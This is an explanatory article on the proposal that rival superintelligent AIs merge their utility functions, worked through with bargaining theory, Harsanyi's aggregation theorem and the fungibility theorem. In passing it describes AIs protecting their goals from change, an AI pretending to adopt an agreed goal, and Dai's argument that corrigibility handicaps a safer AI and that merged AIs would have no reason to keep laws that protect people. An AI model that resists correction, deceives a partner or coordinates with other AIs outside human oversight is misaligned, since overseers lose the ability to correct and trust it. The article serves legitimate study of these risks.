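# Merging utility functions when expanding AIs meet

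## What is the proposal, and who made it?

A merger of utility functions is a proposed settlement between two powerful AI systems that have different goals. The two AIs would hand their resources to a single agent with a jointly agreed goal, or would both rewrite themselves to have that goal, instead of fighting or dividing up territory and keeping their separate goals. The agreed goal would weight each side's values in proportion to its power. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed the idea on a mailing list in 2008. The blogger Scott Alexander brought it to a wider readership in 2018 under the name "values handshake". Nobody has built such AIs, so the arguments about the proposal come from decision theory and bargaining theory, not experiment.

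In Alexander's story, humans make an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy make one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. The two expand until they meet. Both predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them and the thumbtack AI a 40% chance. They could fight anyway, or sign a treaty that gives each of them part of the universe. Alexander thought that superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) would have a better option if they trusted each other. Both would replace their programming with that of a successor they had agreed on, which would try to convert the universe into a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks.

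### Utility functions and Pareto-optimal outcomes

In this kind of writing, an AI that "wants" paperclips has a certain utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The AI prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. The simplest rule for the paperclip AI would score a possible future by the fraction of the universe's usable matter that ends up as paperclips, so a future with nothing but paperclips scores 1 and a future without any scores 0. The thumbtack AI's rule does the same for thumbtacks, so it gives the all-paperclip future a 0.

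Expected utility extends the rule to gambles: the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For the paperclip AI, a war that it wins 60% of the time is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. For the thumbtack AI, the same war is worth 0.4. If the fighting would destroy a tenth of the matter, whoever won, these values fall to 0.54 and 0.36. A peaceful future with 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks is worth 0.6 and 0.4, so each AI prefers it to war, even though neither cares about the other's product.

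Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal if no change could improve it for one side without making the other side worse off. The war is not Pareto-optimal, because the peaceful future is better for both sides. The peaceful 60–40 future is Pareto-optimal, because all the matter is in use and every extra paperclip would mean one fewer thumbtack. But peaceful 90–10 and 50–50 splits are Pareto-optimal too, so the criterion rules out waste without determining who gets what. In Alexander's story, the odds of victory determine the split. This is plausible because the thumbtack AI would turn down a 90–10 deal, which is worth 0.1 to it, when it can expect 0.36 from fighting.

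For a single successor to carry out the compromise, it needs a utility function of its own that combines the other two. The usual suggestion is a weighted average, in which each side's utility is multiplied by a number, its weight:

merged utility = 0.6 × (paperclip utility) + 0.4 × (thumbtack utility)

An agent with this function would not necessarily make the two goods in a 60–40 ratio, because a weight is not a share of output.

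### Where the idea came from

The proposal is ten years older than Alexander's essay. It grew out of a discussion on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and other far-future technology. Dai was already well known in cryptography. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists the software library Crypto++ and b-money, a 1998 scheme for digital cash that the bitcoin white paper later cited. According to the same timeline, Dai started an SL4 thread titled "prove your source code" on 14 July 2008, about how two superintelligences could prove to each other what programs they were running.

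In *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dai (2009) explained why anyone would want such a proof. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. An AI could safely cooperate if it knew that its opponent would cooperate exactly when it did. But the opponent would like to give that impression and then cheat, so the first AI has to spend resources on checking.

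Tim Freeman, another contributor to SL4, answered Dai's question with a procedure. An AI that wants to prove what program it runs agrees to let a new machine replace it. Both AIs monitor the machine's construction and see which program goes into it. The old AI then shuts down and gives the new machine everything it owns. Dai thought that this would work but would take a lot of resources, so even superintelligences might use it only when the stakes were high. In Alexander's story, the stakes are about as high as they could be. Dai later called the technique secure joint construction. It produces a merger if the second AI also shuts down and gives its resources to the same machine.

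The merger proposal dates from 16 July 2008, two days after the thread on source code began. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, started from the choice between trading and merging that two companies face when they want to work together. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, the expense of getting managers and employees to serve the owners' interests instead of their own.

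Dai observed that AIs face the same choice, but that merging would require less supervision. A merged company has to supervise its staff for as long as it exists. Two AIs that build a third to pursue an agreed utility function only have to check it once, during construction, because a machine with exactly that goal has no private interests to pursue. Dai also thought that checking a new machine would be much easier than establishing what program an existing AI is running. The reduction in supervision depends on the builders knowing how to give a machine exactly the goal they agreed on, which Dai assumed they would.

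Dai tentatively concluded from this that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only a singleton, an agent with no rivals, remained. This singleton would maximise a weighted average of all the original utility functions. Dai noted that the argument seems to treat an intelligence as merely a machine for maximising something, a view Dai had earlier argued against. Dai's partial answer was that an AI may have some goals that do not fit this view, such as finding answers to philosophical questions, but once it has satisfied them, its work on the remaining goals can count as maximising.

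Within two months Dai had found a difficulty. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) also features an AI that wants paperclips, this time opposite one that wants staples. Any share below 60% of the universe is worth nothing to either of them. A successor that maximised a weighted average of their utility functions would put all its resources into whichever goal was likelier to succeed. The AI with the less likely goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might reject a successor that is rational by the standards of ordinary decision theory but accept one that is not. Someone can therefore defend the idea that AIs would merge without claiming that the merged AI would maximise a weighted average.

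Dai continued the discussion from 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Alexander published his essay on 1 April 2018, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) released a version the next day. Alexander described values handshakes as "a proposed form of trade between superintelligences" and gave them only a few paragraphs in a longer argument. The essay added a vivid example with specific odds, and most readers who know the idea know it through that example.

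A year later Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, asked what would follow for people if AIs could merge. Dai considered it likely that AIs would coordinate more cheaply than humans do, and on a larger scale, for example by combining their utility functions. The economist Robin Hanson had compared a future of vastly more capable robots to a country where one might retire. People would have few skills to offer there and would mostly need the inhabitants to respect their property rights. On this view, it makes sense to help today's legal institutions survive, so that robots use the same law among themselves as they use with humans. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves, and so would have no reason to maintain a legal system that happened to protect people too.

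The other consequence concerns AI safety. Some researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that a human can shut them down or change how they work. A corrigible AI seems unable to merge with one that is not corrigible, or that answers to different humans, because the successor could not keep both arrangements. If merging is a large advantage, then a safety method that prevents it puts the safer AI at a disadvantage. Dai presented this as a reason for pessimism about certain safety methods and asked whether readers agreed with the premise. Dai (2025) raised the concern again in November 2025 in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which links to the 2019 post in a list of AI risks that researchers, company leaders and policymakers may still need help to understand.

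### Two forms of merger

Dai's first message described two ways to carry out a merger. In one, the two AIs build a third and transfer all their information and physical assets to it, leaving a single agent. In the other, the AIs stay separate, keep what they have, and modify themselves to maximise the common utility function. Two machines remain, but they have the same goal and so no reason to fight. Dai proposed this second method for minds that cannot merge outright, and expected it to work just as well if somebody could verify and enforce the agreement.

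That proviso matters because one AI could cheat. Suppose the thumbtack AI honestly rewrites itself and the paperclip AI only pretends to. The thumbtack AI's resources then serve a goal that favours paperclips, the paperclip AI's resources serve paperclips alone, and nobody is left who would want to retaliate for the sake of thumbtacks. Dai suggested that a trusted third party could check the rewriting. A group of minds could then combine step by step, which Dai called "voluntary borgification" (after the Borg, the collective mind in *Star Trek*). The process might stop at two combined minds, because no third party would be left to check the last agreement.

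In Alexander's story, which is a case of this last kind, two AIs each rewrite themselves with nobody else present. Alexander avoided the problem by supposing that the superintelligences trusted each other. Freeman's procedure is another solution, since an AI that lets a jointly monitored machine replace it has in effect rewritten itself while the other AI watched. With that procedure, the two forms differ mainly in how many machines exist afterwards and where they are.

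### Two ideas that share the name or the setting

A merger of utility functions averages the scores that two agents give to outcomes. Engineers also talk about merging neural networks, but they mean averaging the networks' weights, the many internal numbers that determine how each network behaves. They do this with two networks that have the same layout, hoping to get one network with the skills of both. Averaging the weights of a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI might well produce a machine that pursued neither goal, and AIs from different galaxies would be unlikely to share a layout. Even if each AI stored its utility function as a neural network, the successor could leave both networks unchanged, run them on each possible outcome, and combine the two scores.

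The proposal is separate from the later part of Alexander's essay, which discusses acausal trade, meaning trade between agents that can never meet or communicate, each of which predicts what the other would agree to and acts accordingly. Alexander imagined superintelligences in separate universes making values handshakes in this way until they had all adopted one average set of values, and he compared the result to God. Issawiki's commentary page on the essay, also titled *The Hour I First Believed*, notes that publication on April Fools' Day gave Alexander plausible deniability. It still treats the argument as serious and finds something like its conclusion plausible, but doubts several of the steps. For example, some superintelligences might start out with a way of making decisions that never leads them to trade acausally, and so remain isolated. Two superintelligences might also make a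 handshake only with each other.

Neither doubt does much to weaken the case for a merger between AIs that meet in space. They can send each other messages, inspect each other's machinery and hand over matter, and the proposal requires only a handshake between two parties. Someone can accept it and reject all of the essay's claims about other universes.

### What the proposal needs

A merger of this kind depends on three conditions:

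- Each AI can check that the other has really adopted the agreed goal and handed over what it promised.
- Neither AI can conquer the other cheaply, because an AI that could do so would have little reason to share.
- Each AI's goals can change with its own consent, although an agent that cares about its present goal would normally try to protect it.

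## Why merge instead of fighting, drawing a border or trading?

Even if two AIs could meet all three conditions, each would still compare a merger with its other options. They could fight, agree on a border with each AI keeping its own goal on its own side, or stay separate and trade. A merger does better than war under very general assumptions. Its advantage over a border or a trade agreement is smaller and depends on what the two AIs want and how easily they can enforce a contract.

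### Merger against war

Political scientists have long asked why rational leaders would fight when both sides lose something in a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that under broad conditions there is always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. A common answer had been that some disputes have no such settlement.

In Fearon's model, two sides, A and B, contest something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything. Whoever wins, A also loses the amount *a* by fighting, and B loses *b*. A therefore expects *p* − *a* from a war, and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. If they settle peacefully, A gets a share *x* and B gets 1 − *x*. A prefers this to war if *x* is more than *p* − *a*, and B prefers it if *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Because *a* and *b* are both above zero, there is always a gap between these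 limits, and both sides prefer any *x* inside it to war. Fearon called this gap the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so the more the two sides would lose by fighting, the more settlements they can choose from.

Let A be the paperclip AI, with its 60% chance of victory, and B the thumbtack AI. If war would destroy 20% of what they contest, fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. These add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is what they save by not fighting. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 is therefore better for both. Splits of 50–50, 60–40 and 65–35 are all in this range, and choosing among them takes a theory of bargaining. Powell (2006) used the term "inefficiency puzzle of war" for the question of why states ever miss such deals.

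Fearon's result assumes both sides recognise that there is one true probability of A winning, even if their estimates of it differ. If the estimates differ too much, the two sides may not see the range of deals that would leave both better off than fighting. Fearon imagined two people who can either split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance of winning, the fight is worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than that. If each feels sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

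The result also assumes that the two sides can divide the stakes finely and that neither likes to gamble. Matter is easy to divide, but an AI might like gambling. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. If M is all the matter within reach, a guaranteed half is worth M²/4 to this agent, while an even chance of getting everything is worth M²/2. Even if a war destroyed 20% of the matter, an even chance of winning it would be worth 0.5 × (0.8M)² = 0.32M², which is more than the guaranteed half. Tomasik thought that such agents were rare. Two of them would still do better to hold an even lottery for all of M than to fight, provided that the loser honours the result, because the lottery destroys nothing and is worth M²/2 to each. According to Fearon, Mafia families have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate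 construction contracts.

Alexander listed further losses from fighting. Both AIs would spend resources on weapons that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks. The war might leave the winner so weak that a third party could overrun it. A losing superintelligence might adopt a scorched-earth strategy. Alexander's extreme example was vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy the universe. These losses all widen the bargaining range. If war destroyed half of what the AIs contest instead of a fifth, fighting would be worth 0.3 to A and 0.2 to B, and any split that gave A between 0.3 and 0.8 would be better for both. Alexander also counted the risk of being wiped out, but for an AI that values only paperclips, the 60% chance of victory already includes that risk.

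Alexander added that two superintelligences might both know in advance who would win, which would make fighting redundant. The weaker side still couldn't expect much from a settlement. If A is certain to win a war that would destroy 20% of the resources at stake, and their total value is 1, the war is worth 0.8 to A and nothing to B, so B can hope for at most 0.2 by settling.

The bargaining range is a reason for two AIs to keep the peace, but not a reason to merge, because they would save the same 20% if they signed a treaty and stayed separate.

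### Merger against partition

Alexander gave two reasons to prefer a merger to a treaty that divides the universe. Some resources might be better for making paperclips and others for making thumbtacks, and a merged AI could put all of them to their best use. It could also act as one against any third party, whereas two allied AIs would each want the other to do most of the fighting.

To illustrate the first advantage, suppose two regions contain 100 units of matter each. In the first region, a unit can become 3 paperclips or 1 thumbtack. In the second, it can become 1 paperclip or 3 thumbtacks. If the AIs split each region equally, A makes 150 paperclips in the first and 50 in the second, for a total of 200, and B makes 200 thumbtacks. A merged AI that valued the two goods equally would make only paperclips in the first region and only thumbtacks in the second, producing 300 of each.

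| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| War that destroys 20% (expected numbers) | 192 | 128 |
| A gets 60% of each region, B gets 40% | 240 | 160 |
| Each AI gets half of each region | 200 | 200 |
| Each region makes only the good that suits it | 300 | 300 |
| A gets the second region, B gets the first | 100 | 100 |

Specialising is better for both AIs than a 60–40 division of each region, even though the stronger AI gives up its larger share of the territory. But a border can produce the same 300 of each good if it runs between the regions and each AI gets the one that suits it. If the regions go to the wrong AIs, each makes only 100, and both would rather fight. Two AIs that expand from different galaxies would not necessarily meet at the right border, so they might have to swap territory. A simple border would not work if matter suited to paperclips and matter suited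 to thumbtacks were mixed together in every solar system. If every unit of matter could become equally many of either good, a merger would have no advantage over splitting the territory in half.

Guarding a border also uses resources, which two AIs could save by merging because they would no longer have to defend themselves against each other. Slantchev's lecture notes *The Causes of War* (2005) list the costs of peace among four mechanisms that can lead fully rational actors to fight. In the earlier example, war leaves 80% of the contested matter intact. If the two AIs had to spend more than 20% of it on defence against each other, no division of the rest could satisfy both, and they would do better to fight once.

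In space, a border has to hold while both sides keep expanding. Tomasik considered this problem for rival factions that have not yet left their home planet. They could each take a different part of the universe, or agree on one compromise design and have their self-replicating probes spread it everywhere. Tomasik pointed out that with a single design, no faction can cheat by colonising more than its share.

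A partition does worst when the same matter could serve both goals at once. The Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* discusses such "hybrid goods". For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a shared society of beings who have both. Suppose each AI values a hybrid use of matter 90% as much as its own preferred use. If the two AIs divide the matter equally and each pursues only its own goal, each gets 50% of the value it would get from using all the matter for that goal. If they build hybrids everywhere, each gets 90%.

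A border alone will not get them to 0.9. If B fills its half with hybrids and A does not, A gets 0.5 from its own half and 0.45 from B's, a total of 0.95, while B gets only 0.45. Whatever the other does, each AI does better by not building hybrids, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A merged AI would build the hybrids. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* makes a related argument about a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. It is in each owner's interest to spend on selfish goods, but they may all be better off if everyone switches to goods they all value somewhat.

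However, merging adds little for many goals, such as those that concern different places. Forethought gives the example of a society where most people want a future that fits common-sense ethics, while a smaller group wants the greatest possible total wellbeing. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, both get nearly everything they want. A border also works for a goal that limited resources can satisfy. An AI that wanted only to preserve its home planet would need that planet and some protection, but no say in how distant galaxies are run.

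Goals for which twice the resources are always twice as good, like making paperclips, are harder to satisfy. When two such goals meet, Forethought expects compromise to add little unless a hybrid good exists, because the best use of matter for one goal is likely to be worth very little for the other. Compromise can also add less between similar goals than between dissimilar ones. Two people who worship different gods may gain less from a compromise with each other than either would from one with an environmentalist, since worship that honours one god alone can't also honour the other. For the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, then, most of the advantage of a merger over a border has to come from differences in the resources or from savings on defence.

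### Merger against trade

Trade can also bring the two-region example to 300 of each good. Suppose each AI holds half of each region. A could swap its half of the second region for B's half of the first. Or each could keep its land and work for the other, with A making 150 thumbtacks for B in the second region and B making 150 paperclips for A in the first. If trade can reach the same totals, merging is better only if it uses fewer resources.

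Dai's comparison with companies is based on those costs, which trading partners keep incurring, while two AIs that merge need only one check. The economics behind it goes back to Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), which starts from the standard picture of an economy that the price mechanism coordinates without central control. As AcaWiki's summary of the paper explains, buying something on the market costs more than its price, because the buyer also has to search, bargain, protect trade secrets and enforce the contract. A firm can arise where producing internally avoids these expenses. Firms do not grow without limit, because overheads rise and an overwhelmed manager makes more mistakes in allocating resources.

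AIs might escape part of that limit. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that human companies stop growing when coordination costs, which rise faster than the number of people involved, cancel out the benefits of size. Many of these costs, such as monitoring and auditing staff, come from differences in values. A company whose workers were all AIs sharing the chief executive's aims would avoid nearly all such costs and could grow much larger. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy.

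Even if all its parts shared the same values, an AI spread across many galaxies could not direct everything from one centre, because messages would take too long. Tomasik imagined a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies 110 million light-years across. Representatives sent from the edge as radio signals would take 55 million years to arrive, and their decisions would take another 55 million to get back. A trillion years would allow about 10,000 rounds. Separate AIs that needed a new agreement whenever circumstances changed could therefore wait a very long time for one. The parts of a merged AI could act on what they knew locally, because they would all have the same goal. Trading AIs could avoid some of the delay if both had a presence in every galaxy and made most of their deals within each one.

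How much a merger saves depends on how many trades it replaces. If each trade takes 1 unit of resources to negotiate and enforce, and a merger takes 1,000 units to check, merging uses fewer resources only if the AIs would otherwise make more than 1,000 trades. In the two-region example they need only one trade, an exchange of land. Dai's argument is therefore strongest when new discoveries and new uses for matter keep giving the AIs reasons to trade.

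Hidden information is a reason to merge rather than trade, but it also makes the merger harder to negotiate. Suppose A discovers matter that is ideal for thumbtacks. A may exaggerate how useful the matter is for paperclips to get a better price, and B may then turn down an exchange that would have benefited both. After a merger, neither would gain from this kind of bluff. But the merger is itself a bargain, the largest the two AIs will ever make, and each has a strong incentive to exaggerate its military strength while negotiating it.

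Dai's claim that one check is enough also assumes that the successor will never change its goal. Tomasik thought this would be very hard to guarantee for minds that go on learning and changing for billions of years. Parts of a civilisation that were out of contact might develop different beliefs and values, and eventually come into conflict. A merged AI that faced this problem would have to supervise its own parts, the kind of continuing effort that merging was supposed to remove.

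Trade might become very cheap. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents that buy and sell in ordinary markets lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. They expect enforcement and identity checks to become cheaper too, although they also foresee new frictions, such as congestion and deliberately confusing prices. Forethought goes further and expects that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, with transaction costs that are tiny compared with the gains. An AI that can verify the goal of a newly built machine can probably also verify that a machine will carry out a contract. If so, the technology that makes merging possible would also remove much of the reason to prefer merging to trade.

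Trade also limits the damage from a mistake. If B cheats on one of many exchanges, A can stop trading, but if A hands everything it owns to a successor that turns out to have the wrong goal, A cannot recover anything. Suppose trading would waste 2% of what A could get. Merging is then better for A only if the chance of total failure is below 2%, ignoring the resources spent on checking the successor.

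### Merger as an efficient bargain

An economist might reply that merging is just another name for an efficient bargain. In Coasean bargaining, parties who can negotiate and enforce agreements without using up time or resources are expected to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. Under standard assumptions, any such outcome also maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. In the two-region example, perfect trade leads to 300 of each good, and so does a merged AI that gives both goals equal weight. Caspar Oesterheld, writing about cooperation between civilisations that may be too far apart ever to meet, argued that everyone should maximise the same weighted sum of all the collaborators' utility functions to get the full gains from trade.

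The reply is right that if two AIs made and kept every worthwhile bargain, they would use the universe much as a single merged AI would. In practice, both trading and merging face obstacles that limit what they can achieve, so the choice between them depends on which obstacles are worse. For trade, the obstacles are the difficulty of bargaining, hidden information and the need to enforce agreements.

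Merging requires both AIs' goals to be in a form that can be combined. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a question posted on LessWrong in 2023, objects that future AIs may well have no explicit utility functions, in which case suggesting that they could merge them is little better than suggesting that humans could. The post also compares AIs that read each other's source code to people who try to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans, and concludes that this kind of cooperation would need much better methods for interpreting AIs' internal workings. Dai's giant company avoids the difficulty because copies of one AI can all serve the same person without an explicit utility function. But those copies share an aim from the start, unlike two AIs from different galaxies. Two such AIs could still sign a treaty about things both can observe, such as which of them controls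 which region, without either specifying exactly what it values.

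## What would the merged AI actually maximise?

Suppose that the two AIs do have explicit utility functions, U₁ for the paperclip AI and U₂ for the thumbtack AI, with the same scale from 0 to 1 as before. The standard proposal is that their successor should maximise

w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

where the weight w is a number between 0 and 1. Two theorems support this formula. Yet a successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would not build the 60–40 universe of Alexander's story. If all matter could become either product equally well, it would make only paperclips.

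### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The formula comes from welfare economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how an observer should combine many people's preferences into one judgement about what is best for society. If AIs take the place of the people and their successor takes the place of the observer, the answer becomes an argument about mergers. It needs three assumptions:

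- Each original AI ranks gambles by their expected utility.
- The merged AI also ranks gambles by expected utility, using some utility function of its own.
- The merged AI respects unanimity, which economists call the Pareto principle. If both originals are indifferent between two options, so is the merged AI. If one of them prefers an option and the other prefers it too or does not mind, the merged AI prefers it.

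Harsanyi proved that the merged AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the original AIs' functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the result for two people who receive fruit, and the same steps work for AIs. Let M be the merged AI's score for a future, with 0 for a universe that contains neither product. Take a future with 70% paperclips and 30% thumbtacks, and compare two gambles on a fair coin:

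- Heads leads to the 70–30 future, and tails to an empty universe.
- Heads leads to 70% paperclips and no thumbtacks, and tails to 30% thumbtacks and no paperclips.

Each gamble is worth 0.35 to the paperclip AI and 0.15 to the thumbtack AI. Both AIs are therefore indifferent between the gambles, so the merged AI must be too. It scores a gamble by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, so M(70–30 future) must equal M(70% paperclips alone) plus M(30% thumbtacks alone).

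The paperclip AI is also indifferent between 70% paperclips for certain and a 70% chance of an all-paperclip universe with an empty one otherwise. The thumbtack AI gets nothing either way. M(70% paperclips alone) is therefore 0.7 × M(all paperclips). The same reasoning applies to thumbtacks, and adding the two results gives

M(70–30 future) = 0.7 × M(all paperclips) + 0.3 × M(all thumbtacks)

Here 0.7 and 0.3 are the utilities of the two original AIs. The weights are the scores the merged AI gives to an all-paperclip universe and an all-thumbtack one, and the argument doesn't determine their size. Their sign depends on the Pareto principle, as Pivato explains in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the merged AI only had to be indifferent whenever both original AIs were, a weight could be negative, and the merged AI would work against one of them. The full principle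 makes both weights positive.

Two AIs negotiating a merger have good reason to insist on the Pareto principle, since neither wants a successor that makes choices they both consider worse. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post about building one AI to serve all of humanity, warns that any rule other than a weighted sum can lead to such choices. A comment under the post gives the example of a merged AI that always helps whichever original is worse off. Outcome X is worth 0 to one original and 4 to the other, Y is worth 1 to each, and Z is worth 4 and 0. The merged AI will face a choice between X and Y or between Y and Z, with equal probability. It would pick Y either way, giving each original 1. An AI that added up the utilities would pick X in one case and Z in the other, so each original could expect 2.

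The weights also depend on the scale of each utility function, so a weight of 0.6 has no definite meaning until the scales are fixed. Multiplying all of an AI's utilities by 10 doesn't change the preferences they describe, but the AI's weight must then fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the merged AI's choices the same. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, count this among the objections to Harsanyi's claim that the theorem supports utilitarianism. Another objection, from the economist Amartya Sen, is that utilities of this kind describe choices between gambles and may not measure anyone's welfare. Neither objection is serious for a merger, because the two AIs want a deal, not a measure of total welfare, and they can fix the scales in their contract.

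### The fungibility theorem

Harsanyi assumed that the merged AI maximises expected utility. *A fungibility theorem*, which Nisan Stiennon posted on LessWrong in 2013, does not need this assumption. Stiennon credited the result to the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong.

The theorem is about policies, which are plans for what to do in every situation. Its main condition is that for any two policies and any probability, there must be a policy that gives each AI the corresponding weighted average of its expected utilities from the two. The AIs can meet this condition by choosing between the two policies at random with that probability. When the condition holds, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the utilities, with no negative weights.

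*Proof of fungibility theorem* makes a geometric argument, which can be drawn on a two-dimensional graph when there are two AIs. Each policy is a point, with the expected value of U₁ on the horizontal axis and that of U₂ on the vertical axis. Because the AIs can randomise between policies, the achievable points form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. No achievable point lies above and to the right of a Pareto-optimal point, since any policy there would be better for both AIs.

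The achievable set and this empty region are both convex and do not overlap, so a straight line can separate them. *Separating Hyperplane Theorems* (Border, 2016) proves such results for any number of dimensions, which a merger of more than two AIs would need. The line passes through the chosen point. It cannot slope upwards, because it would cut into the empty region. If it slopes downwards, there is a weight w for which w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂ has the same value all along the line. All the achievable points are on the line or below it, so none has a higher weighted sum than the chosen point. The slope determines the weights. For example, a line that falls by 1.5 for every step of 1 to the right gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the line is horizontal or vertical, one weight is zero.

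This is weaker than it may sound, because someone has to choose the point before they can work out the weights. In the discussion under Stiennon's post, a commenter asked why anyone would bargain to a solution, calculate the matching weights, and then program an AI to find the same solution again. Another comment pointed out that a bargaining procedure may always reach a Pareto-optimal result but match different weights for different sets of options, in which case no single weighted sum can replace it. The reply was that a single set of weights would be enough if the parties chose one policy in advance for all the situations they might face. Dai and Stiennon agreed that an agent whose policy happens to maximise a function need not make decisions by calculating expected values.

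### Weight, share and probability of victory

Let s be the share of matter that becomes paperclips. In the simplest case, U₁ = s and U₂ = 1 − s. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the merged utility is

0.6 × s + 0.4 × (1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2 × s

If the merged AI maximises a weighted sum of paperclips and thumbtacks, and both take the same resources to make, then any weight above 0.5 on paperclips leads it to make only paperclips, because each one adds more utility than the thumbtack it replaces. With any weight below 0.5, it makes only thumbtacks. At exactly 0.5, it is indifferent between all ways of dividing resources between the two.

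The result is different if each AI values additional matter less as its share grows. Let each AI's utility be the square root of its share, so that a quarter of the matter is worth 0.5. The merged AI then makes more paperclips until the gain from one more equals the loss from one fewer thumbtack. This happens when

s / (1 − s) = (w / (1 − w))²

With w = 0.6, the right-hand side is 1.5² = 2.25, so paperclips get 2.25/3.25 of the matter, or about 69%. To get a 60% share for paperclips, the AIs would have to set w at about 0.55. Other powers of the share give other results:

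| Utility of a share s | Share of paperclips when w = 0.6 | Value of w that gives 60% paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| s | 100% | None (at 0.5, all divisions tie) |
| s to the power 0.9 | 98% | 0.51 |
| s to the power 0.5 (square root) | 69% | 0.55 |
| s to the power 0.1 | 61% | 0.59 |

The odds of victory do not determine the weight either. As before, a war that destroys nothing is worth 0.6 to the paperclip AI and 0.4 to the thumbtack AI. With square-root utilities, the paperclip AI would get the same 0.6 from a guaranteed 36% of the matter, and the thumbtack AI would get its 0.4 from a guaranteed 16%. Both therefore prefer peace if paperclips get between 36% and 84% of the matter, which corresponds to values of w between about 0.43 and 0.70. A promise to count each side's values in proportion to its power is ambiguous, since 60% could be the weight, the share or the chance of winning.

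### Flat Pareto frontiers

The graph of achievable points shows why the simplest case is so extreme. The Pareto frontier is the upper right-hand edge of the achievable set. When U₁ = s and U₂ = 1 − s, the frontier is a straight line from an all-paperclip universe to an all-thumbtack one. The line that touches it at the 60–40 point also touches it everywhere else, so no weights single out the 60–40 point. With square-root utilities, the frontier bulges outwards, and a different line touches it at each point.

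A frontier can also have corners. In the earlier two-region example, each unit of matter can become 3 of the product that suits it or 1 of the other. If the merged AI values each paperclip at w and each thumbtack at 1 − w, it makes 300 of each for any w between 0.25 and 0.75, so the AIs would not have to agree on a precise weight. But if the paperclip AI bargained for 320 paperclips, leaving 240 thumbtacks, no weight would reliably produce that result. The merged AI makes 300 of each when w is just below 0.75, and 400 paperclips and no thumbtacks when w is just above it.

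Dai's example of the paperclip and staple AIs is harder still, because each needs 60% of the universe and no division can satisfy both. Success is worth 1 to each AI and failure 0, and both fail if they fight a devastating war or take 50% each. If their successor had a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it tried, or a 94% chance of reaching the staple goal, then with equal weights paperclips would score 0.475 and staples 0.47. The successor would always try for paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. A slightly higher weight for staples would reverse the choice, and the paperclip AI would refuse instead.

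A fair coin flip between the two goals would give each AI a nearly 50% chance of success, or exactly 50% if the successor were certain to achieve whichever goal it pursued. A comment under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* adds the threat of war to a similar example. The threshold there is 90% of the universe, and each AI has a 30% chance of getting that much by fighting. Both prefer the coin flip to war. But if the successor pursued one goal without a coin flip, the other AI would rather fight, because it would otherwise get nothing.

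The successor itself cannot prefer the coin flip if it maximises expected utility, because it values the flip at the average of the two results, and an average cannot exceed the larger number. This follows from independence, one of the four axioms that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list as the basis of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if one gamble is better than another, adding the same chance of some other result to both does not change which is better.

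The same conflict arises for a parent who has one indivisible gift for two children and would rather flip a coin than choose a child. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* traces this example to work by Peter Diamond (1967) and Mark Machina (1989), and shows that even very weak requirements for a fair chance are inconsistent with independence.

### Drawing the weights by lottery

One fix keeps the weighted sum but draws the weights at random before the merger. In Dai's example, the AIs flip a coin and then build a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. In the simplest paperclip and thumbtack case, they hold a lottery with a 60% chance of an all-paperclip universe and a 40% chance of an all-thumbtack one. The lottery is worth 0.6 to the paperclip AI and 0.4 to the thumbtack AI, the same as a 60–40 division, although the universe will never contain both products.

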